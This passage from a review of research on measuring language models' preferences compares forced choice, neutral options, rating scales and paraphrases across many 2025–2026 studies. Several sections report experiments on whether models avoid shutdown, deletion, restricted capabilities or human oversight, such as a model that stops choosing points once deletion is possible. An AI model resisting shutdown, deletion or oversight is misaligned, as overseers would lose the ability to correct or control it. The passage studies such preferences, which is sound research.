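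Huang also tested the formula by predicting Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas. It predicted an average word effect of −0.44 (observed −0.49) and a position effect of −0.37 (observed −0.32). Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word effect and 0.39 for the position effect. For the position effect, reusing the average from the old dilemmas was more accurate than using the formula. The formula explains why near-ties matter, but this test gives little reason to trust its prediction for a particular question.

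Order effects can also change while a model's name stays the same. In a smaller comparison of Sonnet 4.6 between June and August 2026, a related yes-no bias stayed at −0.273, but an order effect shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, so a correction for it calculated in June would have been wrong by August.

### Earlier questions in the same conversation

Question order can also matter when a model answers all the questions in one conversation. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave two human personality questionnaires, with 71 items in total, to models ranging from 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered the items one at a time in a single conversation, and the researchers repeated this in 250 random orders. They set the temperature to 0 to keep out random variation.

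Reordering alone changed the models' answers. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answered 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3. Variation of this size matters for a single item but less for a trait score, which averages about nine items in the larger questionnaire, unless the answers to those items all vary together. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, but this figure does not support so strong a conclusion, and they had no comparable figure for people.

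The larger models may also appear steadier than they are, because their trait scores were more extreme and an answer near the end of a scale has less room to move.

The reordering effect disappears if every question starts a new conversation, because each question then has the same text before it whatever the order. When the researchers reworded the questions, starting a new conversation for each one made answers much more consistent in the 19 smaller models, but less consistent in the four models above 50 billion parameters. Items rewritten to suit a language model were about as unstable as the originals, so the strangeness of asking a model whether it "is depressed, blue" cannot explain the results.

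Reasoning increased the variation in Tosato and colleagues' study but reduced several of the biases in Huang's. These results are compatible because reasoning can remove a consistent bias towards one word and still lead to different conclusions from run to run. Tosato and colleagues also ran their reasoning comparison at a temperature of 0.6, so some of the variation came from random sampling.

Other text in a conversation can have similar effects. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* describes tests that added cues to a moral choice, such as a user's preference, an emotional appeal or worked examples. Some cues shifted choices away from the option they were meant to favour. When models used reasoning, the social cues had less effect and the worked examples had more. Models often identified the cue but reported that it had not affected them,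 so asking a model whether a cue influenced it is a poor check. The researchers recommend testing each cue in both directions.

### Rewording a question

People's answers shift in known ways when a survey rewords a question, but none of the models that Tjuatja and colleagues tested in 2023 reproduced all five of the shifts they looked for. Llama 2 70B came closest, but spelling errors also changed its answers to the questions used to test three of them. Training on human feedback generally made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to the changes that sway people and more sensitive to typing errors.

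People also tend to shift less when they are confident. In seven of the nine models, Tjuatja and colleagues found no link between the uncertainty of the original answers and the size of the shift. This seems to conflict with Huang's finding that bias is greatest near a tie. However, Tjuatja and colleagues measured uncertainty from the spread of the multiple-choice answers, which a bias towards one letter would also affect, while Huang used separate ratings. The models in the two studies were also about three years apart. Some of the reworded questions were also not equivalent. In one pair, the first version asked whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, and the second asked whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden.

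Two studies from 2026 seem to differ on how much wording matters. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026; a different Huang) gave models a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 possible destinations. The models gave a probability for each destination they considered likely. The researchers compared these sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and grows as they differ. It averaged 0.36 to 0.50 between three sizes of the Llama model, and 0.13 to 0.33 between different prompts given to one model. They concluded that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt.

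The 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama gave the same top destination for only 30% of the traveller descriptions, which is good evidence against treating one model's preferences as those of language models in general. The comparison is weaker evidence that wording hardly matters, because its prompt changes added or altered information, such as the traveller's age or education. Older and younger travellers may well want different destinations, so a change in the answer is not necessarily an effect of format.

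The researchers tested wording with only five paraphrases. Their summary measures varied by about 10% on average across the paraphrases, and by about the same amount across different orders of the airport list. These percentages are on a different scale from the divergences, so they can't be used to compare the effect of wording with that of model choice. It is also uncertain whether model choice has the largest effect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the two larger Llama models (0.36) is too close to the effect of the traveller's age (0.33) to tell which is larger. For a single scenario, the gaps between model sizes in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, about the same as the effects of the prompt changes.

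*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested wording much more thoroughly. Five models chose between pairs of numbers, baby names or invented city names in response to 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Each model compared 200 pairs per category, in both orders and with every paraphrase, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per category.

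All five models favoured larger numbers, which won 70% to 79% of their comparisons, and recently popular names. The effect of position varied much more between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time, while the other models chose it 51% to 57% of the time. GPT-5 Mini chose the first city only 39% of the time.

Paraphrasing strengthened, weakened or even reversed some preferences. For all 21 preferences that the researchers tested this way, the results varied more between paraphrases than chance would explain. Part of the variation arose because one paraphrase asked which option the model "would put first", which can be read as a question about sorting. The model usually chose the option that came first in alphabetical or numerical order. But "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also sometimes gave unusual results, even though its meaning had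 not obviously changed. Individual paraphrases tended to have similar effects on names and cities, which suggests that the wording itself had a consistent influence.

The two studies are compatible. Blumer and colleagues compared the effect of wording with chance, while Huang and colleagues compared the effect of prompt changes with the differences between models. Wording can have a clear effect that is still smaller than the effect of changing models.

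The choices also differed. There is little reason to prefer one baby name to another, so many pairs were probably close to a tie, and Huang's yes-no study suggests that small influences matter most in such cases. A traveller's likely destinations depend partly on facts such as city size. A model that writes out probabilities can also indicate that two options are nearly equal, while a forced choice records even a slight preference as a win for one option. Neither study tested the same items with both procedures, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the subject, the answer format or the number of paraphrases.

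## Changing the answers a model may give

A single forced choice doesn't show how strong a preference is, but a large set of choices can, because a model picks a strongly preferred option more consistently than a slightly preferred one. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that language models have value systems of their own. It makes the strongest case for treating forced choices as evidence of real structure, and much of the later work on answer options responds to it.

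### From choices to a utility scale

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually ran each prompt ten times, and they showed the options in both orders.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², for random variation around it. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

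P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance on the scale into a probability. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1. The first should beat the second 69% of the time, because Φ(0.5) = 0.69, and the second should beat the third 84% of the time. The first should then beat the third 93% of the time. If it won only 40% of those comparisons, no set of utilities could fit all three results. A good fit is therefore informative, especially for comparisons that the researchers left out of the fitting.

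The fit improved steadily as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, since a model that only repeated scattered biases from its training text would not be expected to produce a single consistent order.

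Another possible explanation for the more consistent choices is that more capable models are better at identifying which outcomes people generally consider good. The larger models' utilities also became more alike, which the researchers think is probably due to overlapping training data.

Some of the utilities were disturbing. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get such exchange rates, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country:

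U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. A difference of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one when *a* = 1, but a difference of only 0.23 gives the same rate when *a* = 0.1. A rate of ten to one can therefore mean that a model gives a lot of weight to nationality, or that it gives very little weight to the number of lives.

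### Does the missing neutral answer create the preference?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that GPT-4o valued lives unequally because it had no way to call them equal. They asked it to compare lives on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint and on a four-point scale without one. GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally when it had the midpoint, but favoured some countries when it didn't.

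The lack of a neutral option can't be the whole explanation for the original ranking. If GPT-4o had chosen at random, or had always answered "A", averaging the two orders would have produced an even split between countries, so something more systematic must have broken the ties. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o might deny such a preference if asked outright, so they could argue that the neutral midpoint lets it hide one. Khan and colleagues could reply that if a preference appears only when the model can't choose equality, it is a poor guide to what the model would do. Neither experiment tested which answer predicts a decision outside the questionnaire.

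Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these versions. This is good evidence against an effect of superficial wording, but every version required a choice between two outcomes.

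They also concluded that models have learned to express indifference by answering "A" whichever order the options come in. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Their evidence was that averaging over the two orders made held-out choices easier to predict. But a fixed bias towards the letter A would have the same effect, since it would decide only the near-ties, as in Huang's formula for yes-or-no questions. Averaging is sensible in either case, but its success doesn't show that the model is trying to express anything.

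### Improving one option step by step

A model's choices among a fixed set of outcomes can fit a utility scale even if its choices among new outcomes don't make sense. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best. The versions differed in quality or severity, such as a generator ranging from poor to excellent, but not in number. People and GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders, and 100 remained.

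The researchers compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. For each ladder and statement, this produced seven win rates, which should never fall as the versions improve. When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. But only 59.5% of the series of win rates avoided a fall. The figures for models tested both with and without reasoning are:

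| Model | Series without a fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence did not rise consistently with model size within the GPT-5.4 family, contrary to what *Utility Engineering* would suggest. Reasoning considerably raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, made little difference to two of the other models, and lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

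A single changed answer out of 20 can lower a win rate from 0.50 to 0.45 and make the whole series fail the test. Most failures were probably small reversals, because a curve that moves in only one direction fitted the win rates well (an average R² of 0.93). But a model that rejected all seven versions every time would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, but its win rates were notably flat, with a statistically significant trend in only 58% of series, the lowest figure for any model. Some of its apparent coherence may be a lack of response to the improvements.

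Ajayi and colleagues also report that coherence was lowest for religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. Religion had only one ladder and personal freedom had three, so the pattern could easily come from the particular statements used.

Both sets of results can be correct. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart in utility, so cycles should be rare even if a model's preferences are imprecise. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are close in utility, and the Thurstonian model itself predicts some reversals between close outcomes. The AI models appear to rank very different outcomes reliably and similar ones much less reliably. The ladders don't test the exchange rates between lives, because Ajayi and colleagues excluded outcomes that could vary only in quantity.

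### Trade-offs written for AI systems

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) examined whether models choose coherently between outcomes that might matter to the models themselves. It adapted a game from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). In that earlier study, several models gave up points to avoid a described pain or obtain a described pleasure once it was intense enough.

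In the new version, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but picking 3 brings a penalty with an intensity from 0 to 10. Five variants use different penalties, which are shutdown, deletion, human oversight, restricted capabilities and reduced computing power. A sixth instead offers free time for picking 2. A model that cares about a penalty should stop picking 3 as the intensity rises and not go back to it at higher intensities.

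Eight models played all six versions, which makes 48 combinations of model and outcome, and they played each version 50 times at each intensity. Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the combinations. The researchers classed only 5 (10.4%) as coherent and found no trade-off in 26 (54.2%). They concluded that current models lack unified preferences.

The low count depends partly on their definition of coherence. They classed the other 17 combinations as weak, but in 11 of them the share of answers that went to the model's main choice varied by more than 70 percentage points. These 11 missed a higher class only because the change was not steady. The one combination in the top class, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities, is also doubtful, because the prompt for that penalty described the ends of the scale as no shutdown and the longest shutdown imaginable.

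The 26 combinations without a trade-off are hard to interpret, because the prompt told models that their goal was to maximise points. A model that always picks 3 may have no preference about shutdown, or it may be following instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored every penalty except deletion, and it stopped picking 3 as soon as there was any chance of deletion. Its response to deletion is clear, but one penalty is too little to show how the model weighs different penalties.

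Models might also avoid shutdown only because it would stop them earning points later. To test this, the researchers added a sentence saying the round was the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, which counts against the explanation. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers took as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, and this run had a fifth as many answers, so the smaller sample could explain the lost significance.

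### What a coherent ranking can predict

A model whose choices fit a utility scale answers that kind of question consistently, but the same preferences may not influence anything else it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as competitions in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Work done under an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time.

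The models may not have taken the imaginary sponsor seriously. But they didn't ignore it completely, because their work was worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor. The answers about the museum fire are better evidence that utilities carry over to another format, but a model that names the painting it would save is still stating a preference.

### Allowing "equal" and "it depends"

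Researchers often compare a model's stated preferences, which it gives in the abstract, with its revealed preferences, which it shows by choosing in a concrete situation. Most such comparisons use forced choice to measure both. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on using forced choice. They studied 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which earlier researchers had taken from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

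To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked a model which of two values should take priority. They asked about every pair in both orders and five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. To measure revealed preferences, they had the model choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, for example as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Another model had already labelled each action with the values behind it, so choosing an action counted as a win for those values. The researchers used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, to turn the wins and losses into a ranking, then calculated the rank correlation between the stated and revealed rankings.

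They then added two answers, "equal" and "depends", first to the abstract questions and then to the dilemmas as well. They left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
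| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

With 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's two ranks typically differ by about six places, only slightly less than the six and a half expected if the rankings were unrelated. At 0.7, they differ by three or four places. A researcher using the first procedure would report that Llama's principles have little to do with its choices, while one using the second would report that they predict them fairly well.

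With forced choice on both sides, more capable models showed no clear tendency to have a smaller gap (the rank correlation between capability and agreement was −0.2 across 16 models). When models could also give neutral answers to the abstract questions, the correlation was 0.58, which suggests that more capable models stick more closely to their stated values.

### Filtering noise or selecting the easy cases

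Neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the answers to the abstract questions, depending on the model. Mahajan and colleagues argue that dropping them removes weak preferences and leaves the strong ones. This is plausible, since labels and positions should affect a ranking less if it contains fewer near-ties. They also dropped answers without regard to what the model chose in the dilemmas, so they did not directly select cases where the abstract answers and the dilemma choices agreed.

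But dropping neutral answers may have indirectly raised the agreement between Llama's stated ranking and its choices in dilemmas. A model is most likely to give a firm answer when one value outranks the other in almost any situation, and its choices in dilemmas will tend to match that answer. Pairs whose order depends on the situation drop out of the stated ranking, although an abstract principle is the poorest guide to a decision in those cases. If so, the correlation of 0.7 applies to Llama's firm priorities but not to its stated preferences in general.

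Dropping neutral answers can also distort the ranking. Each value's score is the share of its decisive comparisons that it wins. A value that beats two weak rivals and draws neutral answers against the other thirteen therefore scores 100% and ranks above a value that wins twelve of its fifteen comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues excluded only models with more than 99% neutral answers, so a ranking of 16 values could in principle depend on about a dozen answers out of 1,200.

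When neutral answers were dropped on both sides, including the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero. This is a further problem for the idea that dropping them simply removes noise, which should have raised the correlation again. The researchers attribute the fall to many models giving neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, which left too few choices for a stable ranking. If they are right, the near-zero correlations mostly reflect missing data and aren't evidence that the models act against their values.

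The forced answers to pairs that later received a neutral answer could be used to distinguish noise from selection. If those forced answers predicted choices in the dilemmas, the neutral option hid real priorities; otherwise, they were probably noise. The comparison would also need identical wording in both conditions, since some of the increase may come from the wording. The forced-choice condition reproduced an earlier procedure with questions such as which value is "more important to uphold", while the new questions asked which should take priority in a conflict.

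A model that answers "depends" may not be indifferent between the two values. Someone asked whether privacy outranks safety could sensibly say that it depends on whose privacy and how great the danger is. A model might also choose "depends" because training has rewarded caution, or because of where the option appears in the list. The prompts swapped the two values between A and B but always listed "equal" as C and "depends" as D, so any bias towards later options would have increased the number of neutral answers.

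Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions and telling it to follow the order strictly. This rarely improved agreement and made it worse for the Claude models. A strict order may poorly summarize priorities that a model had mostly described as equal or dependent on the situation.

### Answers that make a good impression

On a rating scale, a model can give itself high marks for every admirable trait. Psychologists use the term "socially desirable responding" for the tendency to choose answers that look good. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues found that models' scores on personality questionnaires moved towards the desirable end when more items appeared at once. Twenty statements about worry, tidiness and parties are easier to recognise as a personality test than a single statement about worrying. The number of questions in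 a prompt can therefore change the scores even if the questions and answer scales stay the same.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tried to reduce this bias by changing the answer format. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played 50 invented characters with known scores on five traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, openness and neuroticism. Each character answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

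The models rated 60 statements on a seven-point scale. They also saw the same statements in 30 pairs and indicated, also on a seven-point scale, which statement in each pair was more accurate and by how much. The statements in a pair concerned different traits, but their desirability ratings never differed by more than 0.18 on a nine-point scale, so choosing one over the other would do little to make a model look better.

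For each trait, the researchers measured how far the second instruction moved the scores in the flattering direction:

effect = average shift across characters / standard deviation of the shifts

An average shift of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives an effect of 2. A small shift can therefore count as a large effect if it is nearly the same for every character.

With ratings, every model shifted in the flattering direction on all five traits. With matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, although some models still shifted noticeably. The paired format was usually somewhat worse at recovering the characters' true scores, but for most models the correlation with those scores was at least 0.5. Some of this loss may be because the pairs provided only 30 answers, compared with 60 ratings.

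Forced choice offers this protection only if the options are equally desirable. Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Mahajan and colleagues matched their options for desirability. A model that always chose the outcome that is more admirable to prefer could rank outcomes consistently, and a utility scale would fit its choices well.

The matching also depends on whose ratings of desirability are used. Okada and colleagues used ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also among the models they tested, though they checked these against human ratings. Their experiment measures how much an instruction to make a good impression changes the answers in each format. A model that already presented itself too favorably when told to answer honestly would have had less room to shift, so a small change does not guarantee that those answers were accurate.

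## The same items put through several question formats

Studies of AI preferences usually differ in their models, outcomes and question formats, so when two disagree, any of the three could be the cause. In August 2026, two studies kept the models and items the same and changed the format. Hung found that most of the differences between models' preferences changed with the format. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models' ratings predicted their later choices reasonably well.

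### Fifteen outcomes in five formats

Hung chose 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system's welfare. They include shutdown, deletion of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), loss of memory between conversations, human oversight, criticism, repetitive work and being able to leave a distressing conversation. He tested every outcome on eight models with five instruments, five times each, using 11,400 prompts in total.

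| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described outcomes | Utility fitted to the choices |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points until a cost, graded in numbers, gets too high | Level at which it stops |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with a cost graded in words | Level at which it stops |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome it would trade for another | Logarithm of the rate |
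| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose | Utility fitted to the predictions |

A higher score always meant that the model was more willing to accept the outcome. Because the five scores have different units, Hung standardised each model's scores within each instrument. He then estimated these variances:

| Part | Variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 |
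| Format × outcome | 0.3124 |
| Model × format × outcome | 0.1963 |
| Residual | 0.3279 |

Format dependence is therefore

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

and the generalisability coefficient for five formats and five repeats is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

A study that asks one question in one format leaves both error terms undivided, so the coefficient falls to 0.0279/0.5521, or about 0.051. Its results would account for about a twentieth of the variance in how models differ.

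For the coefficient to reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, the error must fall to a quarter of the signal. With five repeats, the error for one format is 0.1963 + 0.3279/5 = 0.2619, and averaging over *F* formats divides this by *F*. Setting 0.2619/*F* equal to 0.0279/4 gives *F* = 37.5, so a researcher would need about 38 formats. Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises the coefficient only to 0.378, while doubling the formats raises it to 0.516. The projection assumes that the new formats would differ as much as the present five do.

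Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size to find out how much format dependence would arise from noise alone. In these simulations, each model had a single planted profile that produced its answers in every format. Format dependence averaged 0.278, with a 95th percentile of 0.365 and a maximum of 0.442, all far below the measured 0.876. The comparison is fair only if the planted profiles differed from one another about as much as the real models' profiles did, because noise obscures small differences more easily. The real differences were fairly small, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95 among the average profiles of the five models in the main analysis.

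### What the models had in common

Hung also describes the coefficient of 0.348 as the reliability of the ranking that a model gives the outcomes, but it leaves out the part of the ranking that the models share. With that part counted as signal and the format × outcome variance as error, the figure for one model's own ranking is higher:

(0.1883 + 0.0279) / [0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25] = 0.65

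Averaging over five formats gives a moderately dependable order of outcomes for a model, but much less information about how that model differs from others. Asking once in one format gives a less dependable order, at only 0.21.

The formats also disagreed about the shared ranking. When Hung averaged the profiles of all eight models, forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, so they are effectively one instrument. The numerical and verbal ramps correlated at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal ramp. A researcher who compared only forced choice and self-prediction would conclude that the ranking was almost perfectly reliable.

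Hung warns that the negative correlation could come from a sign error. Two of the ten correlations between formats were negative, and both involved the verbal ramp. The source for that ramp covered only unpleasant outcomes, so he wrote the wording for pleasant ones himself. A complete reversal seems unlikely, because correcting it would change the correlation between the two ramps from 0.86 to −0.86. An error affecting only the pleasant outcomes is more plausible. Neither error would change the correlation of 0.01 with the numerical ramp.

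The near-zero correlation does not necessarily mean that the answers are arbitrary. The ramps, like the game in *Beyond Mimicry*, include an instruction to collect as many points as possible. Forced choice does not, so the ramps and forced choice may not be good substitutes for each other.

### The exception of human oversight

Hung also analysed each outcome separately. The coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. The oversight result means that some of the five models accept oversight more readily than others, and that new formats would probably rank them similarly. It does not show that any of them wants to be overseen. The oversight coefficient was the highest of 15 estimates, each based on only five models, so its true value may well be lower.

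The coefficient was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and keeping memories. Models can still respond differently from each other when the coefficient is zero. They did for weight deletion, but the differences between them changed with the format, which is why it had the largest model × format variance of any outcome (0.683).

### How far to trust the estimate

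The main analysis excluded three of the eight models because it needs a score for every combination of model, format, outcome and repeat. Hermes 3 often ran past the length limit. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the prompts and answered exactly zero to every exchange-rate question that produced a score. Llama 3.1 70B was missing only about five of its 375 scores. The figure of 0.876 therefore comes from GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models, and it may not hold for Claude.

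The exchange-rate format also caused problems among the remaining models. Gemini answered zero 96% of the time, and standardising its answers magnified the few that weren't zero. Format dependence stayed between 0.813 and 0.934 whichever format Hung removed, and between 0.784 and 0.925 whichever model he removed, so this problem doesn't explain the overall result. Standardising also erased any overall difference between models or between formats, so the study can't show whether one model is generally more accepting than another.

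Hung worked alone during a short research sprint and collected the answers through one service in 102 minutes. He set his main analysis rules before collecting the answers, though not in a public registry. He didn't have time to build a behavioural task he had planned. The result is a strong reason to distrust a profile from a single format, but the exact percentage needs a replication with more models.

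### Ratings, choices and free answers to the same dilemmas

In a larger study, Chetvergov and colleagues tested 35 configurations of mostly small, open-weight models (20 assistants and 15 base models) on 5,144 situations from four collections. Each rated responses on a scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer to each situation.

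To test whether ratings predicted choices, the researchers gave a model 1 point for choosing the response it had rated higher, 0 for choosing the other and 0.5 if it had rated them equally. If ratings were unrelated to choices, the average score would be 0.5. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to calculate a score, and all 17 scored above 0.5 in each of the four collections. Ten of them also met the researchers' requirements for coverage and consistency, and these ten had a median score of 0.73. The other seven all had gaps in their ratings or choices, so they failed mostly because of missing data. Tied ratings pull the score towards 0.5, so 0.73 may understate how well a clear difference in ratings predicts a choice.

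Rankings of Schwartz's ten values had a median correlation of 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Ratings and choices have an advantage because they concern the same written responses, which have the same value labels in both formats. Free answers are new text that a scorer has to label, so labelling errors lower their correlations with the other two formats.

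After a model wrote its own answer, the researchers asked it to choose between that answer and each prepared response, showing each pair in both orders. A comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the prepared response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the requirements preferred their own answers. Their median score was 0.79, so the typical model chose its own answer in both orders at least 79% of the time.

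This pattern, which the researchers call behavioural continuity, may have little to do with values. The free-answer prompt called for a recommendation and the reasons for it, so a model's own answer could include reasons, while many of the prepared responses were brief suggestions. A model might choose the fuller answer regardless of who wrote it. Including answers written by other models would help separate a preference for one's own view from a preference for fuller answers.

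### Five scorers reading the same text

The researchers also ran the model's free answers through five automatic scoring procedures, three of which used a classifier called DeBERTa.

| Scorer | Answers in which it found any value | Same top value as DeBERTa by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama | 53.1% | 31% |
| DeBERTa on extracted statements | 96.3% | 59% |
| DeBERTa by sentence | 97.1% | (reference) |
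| DeBERTa on the whole answer | 97.1% | 82% |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 32% |

Running the same classifier on whole answers instead of sentences changed the top value in almost a fifth of cases. ValueLlama, the main scorer, found no value in nearly half of the answers. As a result, no configuration met the researchers' coverage requirement for claiming that its value profile carried over between formats, and they treat the correlations between profiles as exploratory.

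Three people also labelled each of 200 answers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. FULCRA came closest to the majority's labels, although it could be compared on only 91 of the answers. Its poor agreement on the top value doesn't contradict this, because it found several values in 95.7% of answers, usually with almost no gap between the highest two. It could detect the right values and still rank a different one first. GLM-4.7-Flash therefore appeared to put Security first in its own advice partly because of the scorer.

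### What the hidden states added

The researchers also recorded the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained a simple statistical predictor, called a probe, to recover each answer from these numbers. Among the assistants, the median correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.81 just before the answer and 0.87 afterwards. For choices, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. When the model chose between its own answer and a prepared one, accuracy was 0.5 beforehand and 0.64 afterwards.

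The increase is unsurprising because the states recorded after the answer contain the answer itself. The earlier states are more useful evidence. They held much information about an upcoming rating or choice, but the probe found none about whether a model would pick its own answer. The strong preference for its own answer may still have been present in a form that a simple probe could not detect.

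Probes trained on one collection of dilemmas predicted ratings well in the others, but did worse than the baseline at predicting choices. This suggests that the way the models represent choices depends more on the kind of dilemma. The researchers tested this transfer between collections and between related models, but not between formats. Training a probe on ratings and testing it on choices would be a more direct test of whether the models use the same internal information for both formats.

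### Why the two studies give different impressions

Hung measured how models differ from one another, while Chetvergov and colleagues measured whether each model answered consistently across formats. If every model rates a sensible response highly and then chooses it, that consistency counts in full in the Chetvergov study but not at all in Hung's headline figure.

If the shared ranking is included, Hung's components imply an average correlation of about 0.27 between one model's profiles in two different formats. This is still lower than their 0.73, but closer to it than 0.05 is.

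The formats may explain much of the remaining gap. Rating a response and choosing it over another are similar tasks about the same sentence in the same situation. Stating an exchange rate is much less like collecting points until a downside becomes too great. In both studies, agreement was high between similar formats and lower between dissimilar ones. The studies also covered different topics, and training text contains far more opinions about how to treat a friend or colleague than about whether a model should mind running as several copies at once. Averaging over thousands of situations also removes more noise than averaging over five repeats.

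The results are therefore compatible. A model's rating of a concrete response is fair evidence of what it will choose among similar responses, but weaker evidence of which values will appear in its own writing. Hung's results give little reason to expect a single format to show how one model's attitude to shutdown differs from another's.

### Changing the task around the question

Both studies asked their questions outside any practical task, but in use a model might make the same decision while writing an essay or a social media post. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task, which they call the deployment context, and kept the format fixed as a choice between A and B. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason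 in writing before they chose.

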